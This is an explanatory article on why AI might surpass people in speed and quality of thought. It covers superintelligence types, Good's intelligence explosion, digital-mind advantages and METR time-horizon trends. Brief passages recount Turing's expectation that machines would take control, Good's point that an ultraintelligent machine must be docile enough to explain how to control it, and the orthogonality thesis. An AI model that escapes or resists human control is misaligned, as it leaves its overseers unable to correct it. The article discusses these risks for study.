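# Why AI might become smarter and faster than people, and the case for building AI that helps people decide

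## What does it mean for an AI to be smarter or faster than a person?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that takes thought when a person does it, such as translating a letter, proving a theorem or planning a journey. For most of the field's history, its programs were specialised, and one that played chess could do nothing else. Today's leading systems are general-purpose, so the same one can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. Some researchers expect such systems to overtake people in nearly all cognitive work. They use the word superintelligence for a system that would greatly exceed the best people at that work. Superintelligence remains hypothetical, and much of the disagreement about it starts with the words "smarter" and "faster", which cover several different things.

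### How a language model works

Most of these systems are language models or were developed from them. They are built with deep learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as learning from examples instead of from hand-written instructions. Each model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next.

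Training sets the weights. A computer takes a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly every token, which is a word or a piece of one). If the network gave probability p to the word that did come next, its error is −log p. With natural logarithms, that is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and the cycle repeats over an enormous quantity of text. The network picks up whatever improves its predictions, including the rules of grammar and facts such as the boiling point of water, without anyone programming them in. Bengio and colleagues explain that in models that process images, the early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces and objects. The inner workings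 of the finished models remain poorly understood.

Developers then refine the model in a stage called post-training, using, for instance, examples of good answers, people's ratings, or problems whose solutions a program can check. Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. The network takes the user's text and computes probabilities for the next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again for the following token. A model can also generate intermediate steps before its final answer, which has brought large gains in mathematics, programming and science.

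All of this uses compute, the amount of calculation needed to train or run an AI system. More compute in training can allow a larger network or more text, and more compute during use can let the system work through a problem at greater length. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars for chips, data and specialised labour combined.

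An agent is a system that acts, whereas a language model on its own only produces text. Usually, a program passes the model's output to a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats this until the task is done or somebody stops it. If someone asks for a cheap flight, a plain model describes how to look for one, while an agent can search the airlines' sites and make the booking.

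### Goals and alignment

Here, a system has a goal if its actions keep steering towards some outcome when circumstances change, whatever happens inside it. A homing missile has a goal in this sense because it turns when its target turns. The system doesn't need to have wishes. The statistician I. J. Good discussed a similar question in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he considered the objection that a machine without pleasure or pain cannot have motives. One of his replies was that homing missiles behave as if they had motives.

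A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it serves some other goal. Someone saving for a deposit wants the money to buy a house, and may want the house for the sake of a family. If they no longer wanted the house, they would stop saving for it. The distinction matters for machines because an observer who sees a machine pursue only an instrumental goal cannot tell which final goal it serves.

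Alignment is the match between what a system tries to do and what the people it serves want. Capability is what a system can accomplish on a given range of tasks, whatever its goals. A clumsy interpreter who is loyal to his client is aligned but not very capable. A brilliant interpreter paid by the other side is misaligned, and his skill makes matters worse for the client. Either interpreter can produce poor results for the client, so you can't tell from the results alone whether alignment or capability is missing.

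### Intelligence as capability across tasks

Intelligence here means capability across a wide range of tasks, whether or not the machine understands or feels anything. Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, took a similar approach in 1950. Good recounts that Turing defined thinking, for the purposes of one paper, as the ability to answer questions over a teleprinter the way a human would.

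Under this definition, performance on each task can be measured, but combining those measurements into a single score requires someone to decide which tasks count and how much weight each one gets. Two people who agree on every test result can therefore still disagree about whether a machine is more intelligent than a person.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways an intellect could be superintelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, compares them to three ways a baker can improve: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

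A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. If a bookkeeper needs a working year of 2,000 hours to put a firm's accounts in order, a system that worked in the same way at a hundred times the speed would finish in 20 hours, with no insight that the bookkeeper lacked. The outside world would seem very slow to such a system, and would sometimes delay it. If the accounts depended on a letter from the bank, the system would have to wait for the letter as long as the bookkeeper would.

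A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing organisation or mind across many general fields. A census works on a similar principle. Thousands of clerks can count a country that no single clerk could count in a lifetime, because the job splits into streets and districts. Extra people help little when a job doesn't split. *Superintelligence 5* points out that ten people looking for the same fact on the internet will find it only a bit sooner than one. A person running at ten times the speed would find it ten times sooner.

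Quality is the hardest of the three to picture, since it concerns intellectual work that people cannot in practice do. The closest comparison is with other animals, because a quality superintelligence would surpass people somewhat as people surpass dogs. A dog may live with people for fifteen years and never understand a sentence about next Thursday, and neither a faster dog nor a group of dogs would do better. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, an entry in an online reference work, add the condition that it be at least as fast as a typical human mind, which excludes a machine that thinks deeply but very slowly.

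Groups bring varied knowledge and approaches to a problem, though a fast system could also try varied approaches in turn. A single fast mind can also do a group's jobs one after another without any communication between workers, which can make collective intelligence look like a weaker version of speed. Bostrom thought that the forms of intelligence differ in what they can do directly, but that each could eventually build the others and so indirectly achieve the same things. This claim is limited by how long that might take.

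There is also some reason to doubt that a thousand times as many minds would make a thousand times as many discoveries. In the discussion beneath the reading group's notes, one participant reported a count from four lists of notable advances, in which advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, saying the community cannot absorb most of what its members produce. Others answered that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, and a researcher on graphene (a form of carbon one atom thick) said each of his experiments had to be harder than the last. The count was unpublished, and nobody in the discussion had data to show which explanation was right, but either one would be a reason for this doubt.

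### Why "smarter than people" has no single date

AI systems are improving unevenly relative to people, and Bengio and colleagues call their capabilities "jagged". Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, a contest for the world's strongest school mathematicians, yet struggled to count the objects in a picture, reason about physical space, or recover from a basic mistake in a long piece of work. This evidence dates from before December 2025, and any of these weaknesses may have shrunk since, but the unevenness has lasted longer than the particular gaps.

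Training partly explains why AI is better at some tasks than others. A model learns most where examples are plentiful, and current systems do worse in languages that are rare in their training data. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so a developer can also set a model millions of problems and reward the right solutions. Another part of the explanation is that people judge difficulty by their own experience, and what comes easily to them may rest on abilities that took evolution a very long time to produce. In 1962, when programs could already play draughts, Good thought the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts. He expected the remaining steps, to a human baby and then to a baby Newton, to be mostly a matter of expense.

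When AI becomes smarter than people depends on the task and on whether "people" means the average adult or the best specialist alive. It also depends on the definition used. Bostrom's requires superiority in virtually all domains, whereas Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". By Zuckerberg's definition, an AI with even one lasting weakness would never qualify. Outlook India, reporting the claim of Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang that "superintelligence is arriving", notes that there is no generally agreed technical threshold for it. The same article reports that an unreleased model from the developer Anthropic improved a mathematical bound connected with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, from 41.6% to 67.2%. But the model did not prove the hypothesis, and general-purpose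 systems still made basic errors in projects with many steps.

Bengio and colleagues warn that performance on tests before release often seems to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. They call this an "evaluation gap". A system may therefore outscore experts on tests well before it can replace them at work. But a system can have important effects without being better than people at everything. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a body of real software, which matters for security whether or not the agent is good at unrelated tasks such as counting objects in a photograph.

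### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea that machines might overtake people is as old as electronic computing. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Turing's 1951 warning that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than we do. Turing added that even if we could keep such machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, we ought to feel greatly humbled. He went further elsewhere that year, writing that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012).

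Good, who had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War, turned the thought into an argument. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by stating that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By this he meant a machine that greatly outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is work of this kind, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, that human intelligence would be left far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that man need ever make.

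The claim about better machines follows from the definition, but an explosion also requires that each improvement be no harder, or not much harder, to find than the last, and that nothing outside the design work, such as building factories, limit the pace. Whether recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI helps build better AI, meets those conditions is an empirical question about AI research. In 1962, Good acknowledged that machines might reach a limit and be merely "fantastically useful" for retrieving information, though he thought this unlikely.

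His dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it would probably arrive within the twentieth century. His argument doesn't depend on these dates, but the errors are a good reason to be cautious about predicting the timing.

Good's famous sentence about the last invention applies only to a machine "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary maker Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that quotations almost always drop this condition. People would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, since Good did not assume they would already know. The machine must therefore already be willing to help, and people must be able to recognise good advice on a subject where it knows more than they do. The condition restates the difficulty of control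 without solving it.

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that an intelligence explosion might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Three years later he imagined properly motivated machines that made useful political and economic suggestions, partly to fix the unemployment and overpopulation the machines had caused. He became more pessimistic with age. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's long-time assistant, he suspected that "survival" in his old opening sentence should be replaced with "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

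### The argument in three steps

The case for building AI that helps people decide rests on a more careful version of Good's concerns. AI systems may come to think better and faster than people. Greater capability would not by itself determine what those systems try to do, whether hostile or friendly. This is a reason to work on AI that helps people understand their situation, judge it and choose.

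The claim that AI might become smarter and faster than people is mostly empirical. A small part is conceptual: nothing in the idea of capability limits it to the level of the best human. The rest depends on hardware, performance trends and the returns to further research, and a long stall in progress would be evidence against the claim.

The claim about goals, by contrast, centres on a conceptual thesis, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. We can examine this thesis by reasoning alone. But knowing which combinations are possible does not show which are likely, and we need experiments to find out which goals training actually produces.

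Someone could accept both premises and still prefer to halt the development of such systems, or hope to build a machine good enough to decide for everyone, so the case for AI that helps people decide doesn't follow from the premises alone. It also depends on a value judgement, that people should keep making their own decisions, and on three factual claims: AI that helps people decide is feasible, people do decide better with it, and they can tell good advice from bad. These claims could be false even if the premises are true. They also matter if the premises are wrong and superintelligence never comes, because at least 700 million people already use the leading AI systems every week, by the count of Bengio and colleagues, and in many cases AI is already changing how people make decisions.

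## Why could a machine think faster and better than a brain?

The argument that someone could build a machine more capable than people starts from the physical differences between brains and computers. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) groups the advantages of digital minds into hardware, self-improvement and co-operation, and adds the handicaps of human minds. *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, a page from the research group AI Impacts, reproduces a similar list of ten from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Both lists predate today's language models and describe what a digital mind might have, so it matters for each item whether existing systems have it yet.

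### Why human level is no natural ceiling

Human intelligence came from evolution, which cannot plan ahead. Its designs also had to meet conditions that engineers can ignore. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, gives the example that a human head has to fit through the birth canal. A brain must also grow from a single cell and run on the food its owner can find. People were the first animals clever enough to build a civilisation, and there is no reason to expect the first design that managed it to be the best possible.

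In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that if evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, people should in principle be able to produce it too. They would soon go further if they had used an "extendible" method, meaning one that is easy to improve. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't extendible either, because a more exact copy would be no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Language models are made by machine learning, so if one reached human level, nothing obvious in the method would prevent further improvement.

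Chalmers conceded that people might be at the limit of possible intelligence, or on a local peak with no easy path to anything better, though he found this implausible. A narrower doubt is that language models might end up with only human abilities, because they learn largely from what people have written. The board game Go provides a counterexample. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from an institute that has long warned about superintelligence, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself and far surpassed the best human players in three days. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and score every one. This makes the example better evidence about mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers, than about diplomacy or teaching.

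### Speed and size

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, according to figures that AI Impacts reproduces, while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Because neurons are this slow, anything the brain does in under a second can use little more than a hundred steps in a row. The brain compensates by using nearly 100 billion neurons at the same time, which suits recognising a face but not long division, where each step depends on the result of the last.

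Signals also travel faster in machines. Nerve fibres carry them at 120 metres a second at most, while light travels at 300 million metres a second. If any two parts of a mind must be able to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, they can be at most 60 centimetres apart at nerve speed, or 1,500 kilometres apart at the speed of light. A machine can therefore fill a warehouse and still work as a single unit. Present systems already have this advantage. According to AISafety.info, a current data centre does far more calculation than a human brain, by most estimates of the brain's computation.

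Sotala points out that a mind only 10% faster than another gains more than an extra month of thinking every year. Current language models vary a good deal in speed, depending on the model and service. One that generates 80 tokens a second, for example, produces about 60 words a second, since a token is about three quarters of an English word. People talk at about 150 words a minute, or 2.5 a second, so the model is about 24 times as fast. It could produce the text of an hour-long speech in about two and a half minutes.

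A factor of 24 is a long way from ten million. Each token takes about two calculations for every weight in the network, which can mean hundreds of billions, and each layer of the network has to wait for the one before. The chips also spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. If the model generates 20 tokens of intermediate steps for each token of its answer, the answer arrives at about three words a second, which is close to the pace of speech. (A person may, of course, think for a week before giving a speech.)

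Adding processors speeds up only the parts of a job that can run in parallel. Under Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, if a fraction f of a job can run in parallel, the job runs 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast on n processors as on one. When f is 95%, a thousand processors make the job just under 20 times as fast, and adding more can never raise that above 20. Extra processors may still let a system tackle a larger problem in the same time, or consider more factors when making a decision.

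### Memory, stamina and bias

People can hold only four or five items in mind at once, so they need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. A language model can draw on all the text it is given, which may run to hundreds of pages. Bostrom suggested that a larger working memory might let a machine intuitively grasp some relationships that people can only work out slowly. This is plausible but speculative, since a model can have a text available without understanding it.

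Brains also tire after a few hours, while a software agent can work through the night without getting tired or bored. That doesn't guarantee its work will be reliable.

One human handicap Sotala lists is the habit of answering an easier question than the one asked. Someone who wants to know how much a company will grow in five years may only consider how fast it has grown so far. He thought a digital mind might edit such shortcuts out of itself or never have them. Language models are less likely to have this advantage than the machines he imagined, because they learn from text written by people who take these shortcuts.

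### Copying and sharing

Raising a child until they can work productively takes two or three decades, and Sotala put the average cost of the first 18 years in the United States at over $200,000. Copying an AI system already takes very little time, and the copy needs only hardware to run on.

Digital neural networks can also share what they learn in a way people cannot. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, explained that thousands of identical copies of a network can each study different data and then average their weight changes. If one copy's data calls for raising a weight by 0.02 and another's calls for raising it by 0.04, both copies raise it by 0.03, so they remain identical and each has learned something from both sets of data. This works because a given weight does the same job in every copy. No two brains are wired the same way, so people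 have to explain things to each other in words. In an abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton called the digital copies "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

He has also suggested that networks may be better than brains at learning. In an interview excerpted by Digital Scholarship, he noted that the biggest chatbots of the time knew far more than any person, though they had only about a trillion connections and the human brain has about 100 trillion. But the chatbots had also read far more. At ten tokens every waking second, a person would take in about 17 billion tokens in 80 years. A training text of 15 trillion tokens is about 900 times as long. The chatbots' knowledge therefore shows that digital systems can pool an enormous amount of reading, but not that they learn more than a person would from each page.

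Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program synchronising every hour, so that whatever one copy learned would reach all the others. Present models pool what they learn during training, and their weights normally stay fixed while they are in use. If one copy works out why a program crashes, the others don't gain that knowledge unless it writes them a note or the developer trains the model again.

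Sotala also expected identical copies with the same goals and no self-interest to co-operate perfectly, whereas members of a large human group are tempted to let others do the work. According to a commentary published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, this may not be so simple, because some self-interest might be useful to any very intelligent machine, and even ants in a colony don't co-operate perfectly. Identical copies also share the same blind spots, so a second copy's agreement is weak evidence that the first is right.

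### Editing and new abilities

Developers can change a program, test the change on a copy and keep it only if it helps. The gains from better algorithms can be very large. Sotala cites a standard production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000.

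Editing could make a machine's thinking better as well as faster. Seeing takes a massive amount of computation, but it seems effortless to us because the brain has dedicated machinery for it. We see a blue cup as blue in yellow or red light without having to work it out. We have no such machinery for programming, so we must read two programs line by line to discover that both compute the same series of numbers. Sotala describes a proposal for a module that would perceive this match as directly as we perceive the cup's colour.

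Present systems have less of this advantage than of the others. Developers can change what a model does by retraining it, but they cannot simply find a faulty piece of reasoning in its weights and correct it. Sotala warned that several of the advantages he described would shrink if minds turned out to be hard to understand and modify.

### How many workers could one training run supply?

The ease of copying matters more because the hardware that trains a model can run it afterwards. Let N be the number of weights (parameters) in the network and D the number of tokens in its training text. To process one token, the network multiplies each weight by a signal and adds the result to a running sum, which takes about 2N operations. Training must also work out how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about 4N more operations per token. The whole training run therefore takes about 6ND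 operations. Generating a token takes only about 2N, so the same number of operations could generate about 6ND/2N = 3D tokens, whatever the size of the network.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model trains on 15 trillion tokens over 90 days. In another 90 days, the same hardware could generate 45 trillion tokens, or 500 billion a day. If a person at work produces ten tokens a second, a generous estimate at three times the pace of speech, they produce 288,000 in an eight-hour day. The hardware could therefore generate as many tokens a day as about 1.7 million workers.

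The true number would be lower. Hardware usually runs less efficiently when generating text than in training, because it must produce tokens one after another instead of processing a long passage all at once. Consulting a long text for each new token also takes computation that the figure of 2N doesn't include. Most importantly, a token from the model may be worth less than a token from a person. If the hardware ran at a tenth of its training efficiency and only one token in twenty were useful, the workforce would fall to about 8,700.

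That would still be enough to staff a large company as soon as training ended. AISafety.info contrasts this with science fiction, in which an inventor who designs a robot has only one. But more copies cannot make up for a lack of quality. If a model can't do a task at all, 8,700 copies of it may fail in the same way.

### Does a faster chip mean faster thought?

A transistor does much less each time it switches than a neuron does when it fires, so the ten-million-fold difference in their speeds is a poor guide to the speed of thought. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tries to allow for this by supposing that doing the work of one neural firing takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row. The machine would still think 10,000 times as fast as a person. The supplement acknowledges that this covers only the signal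 a neuron passes on and leaves out the work that determines whether it fires, for which nobody has an agreed figure. The estimate also assumes that someone has found out how to make chips do the right calculations. It gives a reason to think that physics allows machines to think much faster than people, but no reason to expect that a particular machine will.

The brain also runs on about 20 watts, far less than digital computers need. Hinton attributes the difference to the precision that digital hardware needs so that a program can be copied and run on any machine. Computers that exploited the quirks of their own components could use very little power, but each one's knowledge would be lost when its hardware failed, and a replacement would have to learn slowly by imitating the old machine's answers.

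Whether this energy use is too high depends on the work. If the training hardware in the example drew 20 megawatts (again an illustrative figure), the same power could run a million brains. Shared among 8,700 workers, it comes to about 2.3 kilowatts each, which is over a hundred times what a brain uses and about as much as an electric kettle. An employer who can pay a salary can usually afford that much electricity. Energy may limit the number of such workers without limiting how well they think.

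### Work that has to wait

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that the environment, rather than the brain, now limits human intelligence. He noted that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world, and thought that a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a smart person does today. Much of what people can do comes from their tools and institutions. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, call this wider ability "techne" and distinguish it from individual intelligence. A student with a modern telescope can see moons that Galileo could not, without being cleverer than he was.

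MIRI answered the point about IQ by arguing that the cleverest people have brains of much the same size and design as everyone else's, so we can infer little from their achievements about a mind with a hundred times the hardware. Similarly, no one could have inferred from the achievements of the cleverest chimpanzee that people could reach the Moon. As for techne, an AI system can use many of the tools people have built, including software and libraries.

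Waiting is harder to avoid. Amdahl's formula applies here too, with faster thinking in place of extra processors. If a new medicine takes four years of thinking and six years of trials in patients, thinking a thousand times as fast shortens the work from ten years to just over six. Similarly, a machine might draft a law in a minute, but parliament might still take two years to vote on it.

How much faster thinking speeds up work depends on how much of that work is thinking. MIRI considered AI researchers who think a thousand times as fast and have computers, but cannot run new experiments in physics or biology. It guessed, without measurements, that progress might be only 50 times as fast. Faster thinkers could also save time on experiments by choosing better ones or running several at once. Mathematicians hardly have to wait for the outside world, so we should expect machine speed to change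 mathematics sooner than medicine.

### Is intelligence a single scale?

Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists. In his view, humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems.

The theorem gives worlds without any pattern the same weight as worlds like ours, and MIRI used a coin to show why this matters. Laplace's rule of succession predicts the next toss of a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule can learn any fixed bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance. But if the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles near one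 third, while a person soon sees the pattern and predicts each toss. None of these methods beats chance on a fair coin, but some do well in many more real-world situations than others.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) questions whether even people are truly general, and argues that the goal of building an AI that can do everything a human can is a poor guide to the field's future. If this is right, human ability is a less natural stopping point for AI than it seems, and specialised machines could surpass it in one field after another.

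Chalmers showed how to make the argument without a single scale of intelligence. We can compare systems on particular capacities, such as programming or a specific kind of reasoning, and ask which other capacities improve with them. He thought such a link was more plausible for doing science than for being happy, and suspected that high scores on some measures of intelligence would be weak evidence of wisdom. His version is more modest because it requires separate evidence for each ability that matters.

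Chollet has since suggested that intelligence is a ratio with a best possible value, so that improving it is like making a ball rounder. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes Chollet's post and agrees that intelligence isn't like height, but considers the rest mostly wrong. Even if there is a best value, nobody has shown that people are close to it, and a machine could still have more memory or run more copies of itself.

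### What no mind can predict

Some events are unpredictable however clever the predictor is. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, worked out an example with a ball bouncing between three round disks. Two balls that start very slightly apart strike the curved edge at slightly different angles, so they are further apart by the next bounce. If the disks have radius R and stand a distance L apart, the gap grows at each bounce by a factor of at least 2L/R. With R = 2 centimetres and L = 5 centimetres, that factor is 5. After 12 bounces, a gap the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 centimetres, which is enough to make the ball miss a disk. Nobody can place a ball more precisely than the width of an atom without making its speed less certain, so no mind can predict the path beyond about 12 bounces.

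Still, some people are much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and send it up ramps where its path is predictable. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to arguments of this kind, adds that control can sometimes replace prediction. A double pendulum, which has one arm hanging from another, can swing chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. The reply also argues that if chaos kept machines from planning successfully, it would keep people from doing so too. To show that machines can't do much better than people, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities there are to find.

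AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in predicting chaotic systems, though it may still improve predictions of averages and frequencies. A superintelligence might therefore estimate a region's average July rainfall better than any meteorologist, but be no better than people at predicting whether it will rain on a particular day three months away.

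## How fast are AI capabilities growing?

Researchers measure how fast AI capabilities are growing by giving successive models the same tasks and comparing the results. On most of these measures, progress since 2023 has been very fast, and it has probably sped up since 2024. It is much less clear how far gains on tests carry over to ordinary work.

### Where the growth comes from

The most straightforward way to improve a model is to train it with more compute. Doubling both the number of weights and the amount of text takes four times the compute. The returns diminish fairly predictably. Over a wide range, the part of a model's prediction error that training can remove falls roughly as a power of the compute. If it fell as compute to the power −0.1, ten times the compute would cut that error by about a fifth, and another tenfold increase would cut what remained by about a fifth again. To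 keep improving models at a steady rate, developers have to keep multiplying their compute, and historically they have increased it about three- to fourfold a year.

Cheaper chips provide only part of this increase. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of compute has historically dropped by about 30% a year. The same money therefore buys about 1.4 times as much compute a year later, and the rest of the increase has to come from larger budgets. In early 2026 the price rose by 30% in four months, though Todd could not say whether the rise was temporary or the start of a trend.

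Better algorithms achieve the same performance with less compute. Researchers often combine the gains from better algorithms and from more compute into "effective compute", the amount of compute the old algorithm would have needed to match the new result. If a developer uses four times as much compute, and a new algorithm needs only a third as much for the same result, effective compute rises twelvefold. Gains from algorithms are harder to measure than gains from chips, because researchers have to compare old and new methods under the same conditions, and the gain may depend on the size of the model.

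The third source is reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for solving problems. The model attempts each problem many times, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way learn to write longer chains of reasoning at run time and to try another approach when one fails. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that leading scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% in the first ten months of 2025. It adds that such gains came mostly without larger training runs.

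Growth from scaling up reinforcement learning may slow once it takes up much of the training compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of the compute, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. If it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

Longer written reasoning doesn't explain all of the recent progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer without writing out its reasoning. It managed tasks that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes, though the test was almost too easy to give a confident figure. The researchers had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

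### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate. This is easier to picture than a score of 60% on a test, which means little to someone who hasn't seen the questions.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can score. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate or the time taken in quality checks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates its probability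 of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, so odds of 1 mean a 50% chance and odds of 4 mean an 80% chance. METR chooses a and b to fit the agent's results. If b is about 0.7, the odds halve each time the task doubles in length. Raising the odds from 1 to 4 then requires halving the length twice, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

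The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the task takes people. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when it was tested on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

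### From minutes to hours

The table shows 50% horizons for some leading models since 2023. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January revision of its measurements (METR, 2026) and predate a small correction in March. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
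| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

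When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its test results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR had introduced the test only 14 months earlier, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). AI benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models, typically become too easy for new models in this way.

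At the start, the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and 14 of the 170 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR's revision in January 2026 raised the total to 228 tasks and the number of long ones to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks that a model fails to put an upper limit on the model's ability. None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) called the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, because the few tasks of a given length may happen to suit AI well or badly.

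The January revision also shows how much a reading can change when the model stays the same. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mainly because the tasks were different. METR also changed the software that runs the agents. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon went from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 with the new software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's went from 122 to 164, although some of the difference was random variation. Comparing readings from different versions of a test may therefore lead someone to mistake a change in the test for a change in AI.

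In November 2026 METR published results from a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

### How quickly does the horizon double?

METR's estimate of the doubling time is shorter when only recent models are counted. For models since 2019 it is 196 days, which METR gives as seven months. It falls to 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. With the original tasks, the estimates for the two shorter periods were 165 and 109 days, so the acceleration appears with either set of tasks, but its size depends partly on which set is used. Reports now often give the doubling time as about four months.

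Two outside analyses tested these figures. One of them, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human time for each task, which METR treats as exact even when only a few people attempted it. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is less sensitive to such errors because if people really needed half as long for every task, every horizon would halve, but the time between doublings would stay the same.

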